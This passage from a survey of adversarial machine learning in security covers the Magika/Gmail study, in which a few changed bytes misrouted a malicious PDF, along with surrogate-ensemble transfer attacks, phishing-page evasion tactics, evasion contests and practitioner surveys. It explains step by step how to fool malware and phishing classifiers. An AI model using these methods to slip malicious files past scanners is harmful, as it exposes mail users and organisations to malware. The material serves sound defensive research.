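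Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the model after a bad release. The operator has to keep the old model together with its preprocessing code and threshold, and update any pinned hash when restoring it. Rollback works well against a new fault. If the attacker's files entered the training data months ago, recent versions will contain the same fault, and the operator needs the manifests to find the last version without it. The operator also has to remove the files from the training data, or the next retraining will bring the fault back.

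Reverting to a much older detector means missing much of the newer malware. If the poisoning affects only one program, the operator may do better to block that program with a fixed rule and keep the current model until a clean one is ready.

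## A test on a production system: the file-type model in Gmail

Google published the weights of a file-type classifier called Magika while Gmail was using the same weights to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment, so attackers could get them too. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that changing a few bytes of a file could make Magika misidentify its type, and they used this method to get a malicious PDF through Gmail. They then tested several ways to protect the model, and Google deployed one of them.

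### Why a misrouted file escapes

The most thorough malware scanners specialise in one kind of file, such as PDFs or Windows programs. Running all of them on every attachment would take too much computing time, so Gmail works in stages. A fast check looks for signatures of known malware, then Magika and other file-type classifiers identify the attachment's type, and a scanner for that type examines it. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues report in *Magika* (2024) that Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. They estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office scanners that would not otherwise receive them.

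Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and a small neural network assigns the file to one of 113 types. An error at this stage can keep malware from reaching the scanner that would have recognised it. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 2% of them. If misclassification sends 90% of an attacker's PDFs to the wrong scanner, the system catches only 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 2%, or 11.3%. Improving the PDF scanner to 99% would raise this only to 11.7%.

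Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers could use the public Magika model to search for small changes that mislead it. Gmail still added Magika to its other classifiers because it was more accurate on many important file types.

### Full knowledge without inside access

Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail ran the public version of Magika. They sent several files through Gmail, and its model behaved like the public one. The two had identical weights, so anyone who made the same guess could have read the production model's weights without access to Google's systems. The researchers worked at Google and had the Gmail team's permission, but the attack needed only the published weights.

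An attacker with the weights can do the whole search on her own computer. She calculates which of the 1,536 bytes affect the verdict most, tries replacements for them, keeps the best and repeats. She sends nothing to Gmail until the file is finished, so query monitoring, rate limits and penalties for flagged queries can't interrupt the search.

The test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types. When the researchers ignored whether a file would still open, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of the files. They then tried problem-space attacks, which change only parts of a file that the program opening it ignores, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and with no limit on changes every attack succeeded. Office files needed the most changes.

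The 13-byte result comes from about 70 files in seven common formats, and it measures only how often Magika misidentified the file type. The files came from Magika's own test data, from which its developers had removed any VirusTotal sample that an antivirus engine flagged, so most were probably harmless.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. In most common binary formats, an attacker can change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without affecting what the file does. The byte counts are more useful for comparing defences.

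### One malicious PDF in Gmail

To test the whole system, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had not detected, so that the signature check would not stop it. They altered it until both Magika and older file-type tools misidentified its type. When they emailed the altered file from one of their own accounts to another, Gmail delivered it.

Gmail also uses file names, which restricted the attack. It blocks attachments that end in ".exe", and it appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's verdict. The malicious PDF therefore had to arrive without that ending. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, still opened it correctly, but some systems won't open a PDF correctly without the ending, so the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename the file.

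The demonstration proves the attack could work against a large production system, but it doesn't show how often. Nasr and colleagues describe one delivered file and give no success rate for the complete pipeline. They say the right scanner would have caught the malware, but they don't report a trial with the unaltered PDF under the same name. They also report no case of criminals using the method.

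### Private models that more surrogates defeated

Google could keep the public model available and run a different one in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make the private model different. They assumed that the attacker knows the public design, the training method and the defence, but not the private weights or any secret settings. They also assumed that she can collect similar training data and train surrogate models on it, so they gathered about 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, the two sources of Magika's original training data.

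The simplest defence is to train the same design again from a different random starting point. Attacks prepared on one surrogate and limited to ten changed bytes succeeded against the retrained model 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the weights. But an attacker who used more surrogates did almost as well as one with full knowledge.

Changing the network's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, made attacks from a single surrogate less successful. The attacker could improve her results again by training surrogates with many different architectures.

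The researchers next changed the preprocessing so that the private model read parts of the file up to a few hundred bytes away from the usual positions. Attacks built on a single surrogate then transferred to it far less often. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each with randomly chosen positions, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. She needed less computation if she first sent test files to the target to narrow down which positions it read.

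Adversarial training helped only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training had covered. Beyond that, nearly all attacks succeeded. Training against ten changed bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 lowered it to below 90%. At 100 billion files a week, a drop of two percentage points would mean two billion more misclassified files each week, although real mail contains a different mix of file types than the test set.

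Another method changes the public model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied companies that run a large image classifier on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. Attackers who had the small version needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. The proposed remedy, similarity unpairing, retrains the published model to minimise

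$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \lambda S,$$

where $L_{\text{error}}$ is the usual penalty for mistakes and $S$ measures how similarly the two models react to small changes in an input. The number $\lambda$ determines how much weight the second aim receives. For Magika, unpairing hardly affected accuracy and made attacks prepared on the public model transfer less often. But an attacker who knew about the method could train her own surrogates in the same way, and with enough of them she needed far fewer changed bytes.

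### Why several surrogates help

A change that fools one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that surrogate's training or a pattern that similar models all learned from the data. Only the second kind of change transfers reliably, and extra surrogates help the attacker find it.

In an invented example, 20% of the changes that fool one surrogate exploit a pattern shared by all similar models, and so fool them all. The other 80% exploit quirks of that surrogate and fool each other model 10% of the time. An attack prepared on one surrogate transfers 28% of the time. If the attacker keeps only changes that also fool a second surrogate, most of the quirk-based ones drop out, and 74% of the rest transfer. Filtering with a third surrogate raises this to 97%.

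Real gains are slower, partly because models can share some of their accidents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, treat transfer as a problem of generalisation, in which the surrogates take the place of training examples and the target is a new case. They prepared attacks on up to 64 image classifiers and found that the success rate against other models followed

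$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and other conditions. Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, and going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The attacker also needs a suitable search method. If she simply averages the changes that each surrogate suggests, these can cancel each other out.

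Which surrogates an attacker uses matters, as well as how many. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) derives the rule that they should be strong and different from one another, although these aims can conflict.

As in the Android tests, attackers with poorly matched surrogates do worse. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran 13,000 tests on image classifiers and found that attacks lost much of their effect when surrogate and target differed in architecture, source of training images, or class proportions. The attackers in the Magika study knew the model's basic design and drew their data from the same two sources as Google. The same number of surrogates would probably give less transfer against a scanner whose design and training data were private.

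### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The earlier preprocessing defence failed because an attacker could train surrogates for enough of the possible positions. The deployed design uses a secret key that can take far too many values for this. It borrows a step from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method that scrambles data in several rounds. It works as follows:

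1. The software takes 1,536 bytes from the file and divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. It scrambles each block with one round of AES, using the secret key.
3. The neural network, which has learned from files scrambled with the same key, determines the file type from the scrambled bytes.

The network can still recognise file types because the same block always produces the same scrambled block. The standard opening of a PDF, for example, always becomes the same new pattern. Making each block's scrambling depend on the blocks before it reduced accuracy, since the same content then looked different from file to file. Adding more rounds also reduced accuracy. In standard AES, changing one byte of a block alters four bytes after one full round and all 16 after two, so blocks that start out similar soon have little in common.

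One round would be much too weak to protect a message, but the attacker here sees only the verdict, never the scrambled bytes. If she trains a surrogate with a different key, it learns from differently scrambled files, so there is no particular reason to expect a change that misleads the surrogate to mislead the target.

Nasr and colleagues tested this design against an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. The attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The researchers report that none of the attacks in their study still works against Gmail.

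An attacker could succeed more than 20% of the time, since she can usually change far more than 50 bytes, and even random changes can mislead the model if there are enough of them. She can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. In practice, the failures may be concentrated in certain files, and each failed attempt sends the malware to the right scanner. An attacker who searched by querying the protected model directly also did better than one who relied on transfer. Anyone who obtained both the key and the weights could use the original kind of attack again.

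### Secret keys and secret designs

Security engineers are suspicious of defences that depend on secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), a system should remain secure even if its enemies know everything about it except a key. Designs tend to leak, and fewer people can check a hidden design for weaknesses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They allow a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

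The hidden reading positions in the Magika study fail the second condition, because test files helped the attacker narrow them down. Private weights meet the first condition fairly well, since Google can train new ones. But the attacker doesn't need the exact weights if her surrogates are similar enough, so hiding the weights gives little protection against someone who can train many models.

The AES key is a better secret, but to replace it Google would have to retrain the network, which was trained on files scrambled with the old key. One training run of the original Magika took about a week. An operator could prepare a spare model with a second key in advance. It is less clear whether the key meets the second condition, because the researchers tried to discover the reading positions by querying the target but report no similar attempt to recover the key.

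Earlier work on key-based defences had mixed results. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed combining a public algorithm with a secret key, but conceded that keeping the key secret may not be easy. *Sitatapatra* (2019) built keys into image classifiers. An attacker with access to one protected system could still fool it, but the same images no longer fooled a system with a different key. A camera maker could therefore give each bank its own key, so that an attack developed on one bank's cameras would not work on another's. A single shared system such as Gmail's gets this benefit only if it uses several keys. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence for images, so a key alone does not make a classifier safe.

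### What openness costs

A secret key lets Google keep Magika public while protecting the version in Gmail. The public release has practical benefits. Outside developers had contributed more than 100 bug reports and proposed changes by the time Fratantonio and colleagues described the project. Nasr and colleagues add that open models let security researchers study real systems. Their own study is weak evidence for this, because Google's staff could presumably have tested Magika without releasing it.

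Defenders may lose much less security if they disclose less than the model's weights. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied what a defender loses by revealing only whether a model has a defence against altered inputs. They tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers and found that attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. The table gives the average share of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassified under one of the attacks.

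| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice of model secret can choose at random, using the defended model 78% of the time and the undefended one 22%. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

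The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and nothing in the other seven. The loss is small because an attacker can guess that a sensible defender will usually choose the defended model. In the Magika study, by comparison, an attacker with one surrogate who changed ten bytes gained about 55 points from having the weights. The image results don't show how much a defender would lose by disclosing the design of a spam filter or malware detector.

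### Beyond file types

The Magika study covers one model in one company's system, and the attack depended on Gmail using the same weights Google had published. The study can't show how many other security products share that weakness, but it gives their operators a reason to check whether any public model determines which inputs their scanners receive.

The defence may also be hard to apply to other classifiers. Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling works for Magika because different file types contain very different patterns, which remain distinguishable after one round of AES. The differences between a harmful and a harmless program of the same type can be much subtler. An operator protecting a malware detector this way would first have to measure how much malware it still detected after scrambling.

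## Field records, an evasion contest and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out the attack on Gmail. Real attackers are harder to study because they don't publish their methods and companies rarely publish their logs. Apruzzese and colleagues collected some of the most detailed evidence in 2021 and 2022. They described how Facebook fought spam, examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, and reconstructed a contest in evading such detectors. They concluded that real attackers mostly rely on simple tricks and guesswork, and found no clear case of a criminal using a computed attack, in which a program calculates which changes will lower a classifier's score.

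### Facebook's four layers

Research papers often assume that a single classifier reads a post and that its author sees the verdict at once. A spammer on Facebook had to get past four layers of defence:

1. The automation layer checks whether a script or bot is performing the action. It covers people who only read pages as well as those who post.
2. The access layer checks whether the sender obtained her account legitimately or is using a fake or stolen one.
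3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as posting unusually fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with classifiers that recognise nudity or hate speech.

Most laboratory attacks target the kind of classifier that Facebook uses only in the last layer of its defenses. The automation layer would probably stop an attacker who sent Facebook hundreds of similar pictures in a short time.

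The activity layer works because spammers have to reach many people quickly to make money. Few people buy counterfeit sunglasses, so a single post is worth little. Reaching that many people can expose a spammer even if every post looks harmless. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few to try this because it takes a lot of work for little return. The argument is weaker for attackers who can profit from a single message, such as a fraudster writing to a company's accountant.

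A blocked sender usually can't tell which layer stopped her. Each layer can combine fixed rules with several models, and the layers share information. For example, if the access layer flags an account as suspicious but not enough to block, the activity layer may lower that account's posting limit. A separate component then chooses whether to ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or do nothing for now. The same post can therefore have different outcomes at different times.

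Nelson and colleagues' query counts require reliable verdicts and an unchanging filter, and Facebook gives attackers neither. For example, a spammer who posts two versions of a picture and sees only the second stay up may conclude that her changes fooled the content classifier, even if Facebook removed the first because she had posted it too soon after another post.

Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam each layer stopped. Extra components can also introduce weaknesses. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program code that combined several models' outputs. If one model let an invalid input through, the next received input its designers hadn't planned for. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded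 on the first attempt, so the researchers recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Phishing pages imitate the websites of banks and other companies to steal passwords. The commercial detector in the study used several image classifiers, which recognised logos, compared each page's appearance with known sites and looked for login forms. It blocked or allowed most pages automatically and sent the uncertain ones to analysts.

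In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of the uncertain pages, looking for ones whose designers might have been trying to fool the classifiers. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The detector was uncertain about the others only because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo.

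| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, sometimes overlapping | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Partly covered image | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Many of these tactics stop software from reading the company's name in a picture, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. The operator of this detector would probably have gained more from training it on blurred and cropped logos than from hardening it against tiny changes in pixel values.

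Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the 100 pages were computed attacks. A phisher may blur a logo on a hunch or use a program to calculate which blur lowers the detector's score most, and researchers can't tell which from the finished page. They consider guesswork more likely because it takes fewer resources and often works.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers saw only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If a computed attack had worked perfectly, the detector would have confidently allowed the page, and no analyst would have looked at it. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weak evidence that they use nothing else.

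### A contest with four perfect scores

In a contest that began in August 2021, participants received ten phishing pages and tried to get each past seven detectors. They could change a page's code but not how it looked in a browser. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Participants could send as many queries as they liked, but among teams with equal scores, the one with the fewest queries won.

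Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Team | Queries | Average per detector | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place, two people | 320 | 46 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second place | 343 | 49 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third place, one person | 608 | 87 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth place | 9,982 | 1,426 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning pair had the most efficient attack by query count, but the third-place entrant worked alone and finished 30 days earlier. If everyone worked from the first day until their last submission, the pair spent 84 person-days and the individual 12. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference, although these figures give sevenfold. Both numbers are rough because the organisers recorded submissions, not working hours. The fourth team looks very inefficient by query count, but it probably automated its queries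 and needed little human effort.

The scoring rules also affected how the teams worked. From day 12, the public leaderboard showed that the score to beat was 608 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, said they had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leader had needed only a few hundred, they relied instead on their detailed knowledge of web page code. Without the leaderboard, they might have chosen copying, the easier method, and sent thousands of queries.

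Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula leaves out the attacker's working time, which can matter more than the number of queries. At their illustrative price of $0.001 per query, the fourth team's queries would cost about $10 and the third team's 61 cents. Few attackers would do days of skilled work to save $9. If every query also raised a flag that cost the attacker a dollar, the difference would be more than $9,000, and careful manual work would be worthwhile. Penalties for flagged queries can therefore push attackers toward methods that need more time and expertise, even if they don't stop the attack.

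Expertise also decided a 2020 malware contest. The organisers accepted only detectors that caught at least 90% of malware and wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless files. The best detector included a defence against repeated queries and stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding the malware inside other programs, an already well-known technique.

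The two contests and the phishing study predate the widespread use of language models to write code. A model that could rewrite a page in many ways without changing its appearance would do some of the work that took the contestants days or weeks. Skilled labour would then be a smaller share of an attack's cost, and lost accounts a larger one. Evidence from 2020 to 2022 can't show how far attackers have replaced skilled labour with models.

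### Which recorded incidents were attacks

Public databases contain few clear examples of attacks on classifiers. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such a search would miss a report of spam getting through a filter if the report used neither term.

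The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes researchers' demonstrations as well as crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines eight cases, most from this catalogue and the rest from well-known research.

| Case | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
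| Cylance antivirus | Researchers, who told the company | Malware passed after they added text associated with trusted files |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers, who told the company | They built a copy of the filter from data in email headers and used it to evade the original |
| Face recognition service | The service itself, through a configuration error | Anyone could obtain its training data and code |
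| Translation service | Academics | They copied part of the service by querying it |
| Face recognition | Academics | A printed pattern on a hat hindered recognition |
| Voice recognition | Academics | An added sound made the system accept the wrong speaker |
| Bing search | Microsoft, according to Google | Google accused Microsoft of copying search results, which Microsoft disputed |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals | They used stolen photographs and fake videos to obtain $77 million |

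Only the tax fraud was clearly malicious. The two cases involving a spam filter or malware detector were demonstrations. Cylance's customers run its product on their own computers, where an attacker can study it, so Raff and colleagues consider a hardened model one of the few workable defences in that case. The Proofpoint attack affected only one part of a larger system, so they rate its risk as low.

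The true share of attacks that are malicious could be higher than the one in eight in Raff and colleagues' sample, because they left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist posts. That exclusion makes sense in a study of automated attacks, but the phishing study suggests that much real evasion is manual. Their sample also covers only what was in the catalogue in 2023.

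### When ordinary security measures are enough

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not pay for hardened models, because attacks are rare and cheaper measures can reduce the risk. They support this with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and $z$ the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every altered input fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model misjudges altered inputs only as often as any others. If all mistakes are equally costly, hardening pays only when

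$$z < pA.$$

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of a million inputs. The model misjudges all 10,000 altered inputs and 5% of the other 990,000, for a total of 59,500 mistakes. A hardened model with 94.05% accuracy would make the same number. Hardening is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, and the extra cost of training weakens the case further.

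The result changes if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. With $c_a$ as the cost of an attack and $c_n$ as the cost of an ordinary mistake, their cost equation gives

$$z < \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

If an attack costs ten times as much, the operator can accept a loss of up to 8.7 percentage points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, so the calculation doesn't support one recommendation for every company. The calculation also assumes that hardening works much better than it did in the Android tests once attackers had code that the defenders had not used in training.

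The easier measures mostly make attacks less convenient. Operators can require a credit card or a registered key before answering queries, add fixed rules, and retrain the model often enough that old attacks stop working. Retraining may help less than they expect, however, since it hardly hindered attackers in the Android experiments.

They also recommend having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If reviewers find no attack in 1,000 decisions, the operator can be 95% confident that attackers account for less than about 0.3% of all inputs. That could still mean almost 3,000 attacks in a million inputs, and the estimate is too low if reviewers miss some attacks.

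Raff and colleagues also used their own judgement to rate how realistic different kinds of attack are. They called poisoning unrealistic and put its probability near zero. That rating is hard to accept for models trained on public data, because later experiments showed that outsiders could buy expired domains or manipulate antivirus labels. They considered attacks with full knowledge of the model impractical, but in the Magika study that knowledge came from a public download.

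They still recommend hardening for the most exposed models of governments, banks and firms that supply models to many customers. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive once companies have fixed weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

### Why network intrusion detectors are hard to probe

The argument that many computed attacks are impractical is strongest for network intrusion detectors. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that outsiders can't see these detectors' scores or verdicts. Without this feedback, an attacker can't use the search methods that worked against image classifiers.

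As with malware, the attacker also has to change the network traffic itself, not just a list of features. If she makes one packet larger to alter the maximum packet size, the average size and total data change too. She can make changes blindly, with inconsistent results, or train a surrogate model on similar traffic and hope that her attack transfers. The researchers also report that continuous retraining can weaken computed attacks even if the training data contains no altered examples.

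This argument depends on who the attacker is. Employees with access to the alarms can see how the detector reacts. An outsider might buy the same product and test it on her own network, but a detector trained on the victim's traffic could behave differently.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection. A small network with one hidden layer and 30 features resisted gradient-based attacks better than deeper networks that had undergone adversarial training. With the largest changes the tests allowed, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network and more than 50% of the time against the deeper ones.

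These experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and let her change features directly, which the researchers consider unrealistic. They attribute part of the resistance to a function in the network whose slope is zero for negative inputs, which gives less information to attacks that use slopes to calculate their changes. Blind attacks don't need slopes, and the researchers call them the most practical attacks on such detectors. The small network takes little computation to train and is accurate on ordinary traffic, but the tests are weak evidence that it would stop the attackers the researchers expect.

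### Attacks that leave no record

In a Twitter discussion in July 2022, staff of the antivirus company Sophos explained why computed attacks were not their main concern. Konstantin Berlin, its head of AI, said that many attacks of more common kinds already evaded detection. In his view, an attacker also needed a tool that could produce many different malicious files with no obvious trait in common, and calculating the best change to a file was not the hard part. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale.

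Battista Biggio, a researcher who studies such attacks, replied that he had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus product. He wanted to show that some designs, such as models that read a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worried about mass campaigns, while much of the research concerns attackers who try to go unnoticed.

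This difference also affects how much we can infer from the lack of recorded attacks. If thousands of customers receive similar malware, some will probably notice the damage and send samples to the antivirus company. But if an attacker prepares one file for one victim and the classifier passes it, the log records it as an ordinary harmless file. Investigators who later discover the break-in may never find out that someone designed the file to fool the classifier.

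The lack of records is therefore fairly good evidence that computed attacks are not in widespread use, but poor evidence against rare, targeted ones. It also does not show that hidden attacks exist, since the records would look the same if nobody had tried.

After reviewing deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than computed ones and just as hard to defend against. A vendor's priorities may also differ from its customers' interests. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that contracts often protect a security company when its detector misses ransomware, so the customer bears most of the loss.

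### What practitioners report

Surveys between 2020 and 2022 found that few companies had prepared for attacks on their models. Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies in 2020, and most respondents didn't know how to protect their models. Only six were ready to assign staff to building hardened models. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues found that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about such attacks. These surveys measured awareness and preparation, so they don't show whether the companies were under attack.

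In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who worked with AI about the access outsiders had to their systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 people completed at least part of the questionnaire. About 33% said that outsiders could both query their model and see its outputs, while 25% gave outsiders no access to the model, its outputs or its data. Another 7% accepted inputs from outsiders but didn't show them the outputs, and only 8% made the model itself public.

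The next table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that attacks needed in 11 studies of evasion without inside access.

| Number of queries | Respondents who set this limit | Studies that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
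| No limit | 15.6% | 0 |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

The attacks in most of the studies needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few respondents set a limit in that range. Such attacks would still work on the roughly 29% of systems with a higher limit or none. A limit below 100 isn't necessarily safe, because REPLICANT needed about seven queries per app in the Android tests, and the three best teams in the phishing contest averaged fewer than 100 per detector.

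Access to training data was less common, with only 7% of respondents saying that outsiders could reach it directly. But others used public data, which an attacker might be able to alter before the company collected it. Almost half adapted models that someone else had trained, so they also depended on the security of those models.

The sample came from personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI professionals. Only about 14% of respondents worked for cybersecurity companies, and many of the others used AI in areas such as healthcare or cars. Companies that run spam filters and malware detectors may set different limits.

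The most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026), is much smaller, with 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Seven said they actively kept up with security developments. Most expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance.

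Professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone made no significant difference. The researchers ran six such tests, and only one result, for privacy, would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Some of their percentages also don't fit the sample. For example, they report that 95% of participants had worked with machine-learning algorithms, but 11 out of 12 would be 92%.

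Five of the 12 practitioners had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Their examples included poor protection of private data and devices that someone could take apart to see how they worked, so the figure doesn't measure how many had dealt with an actual attacker.
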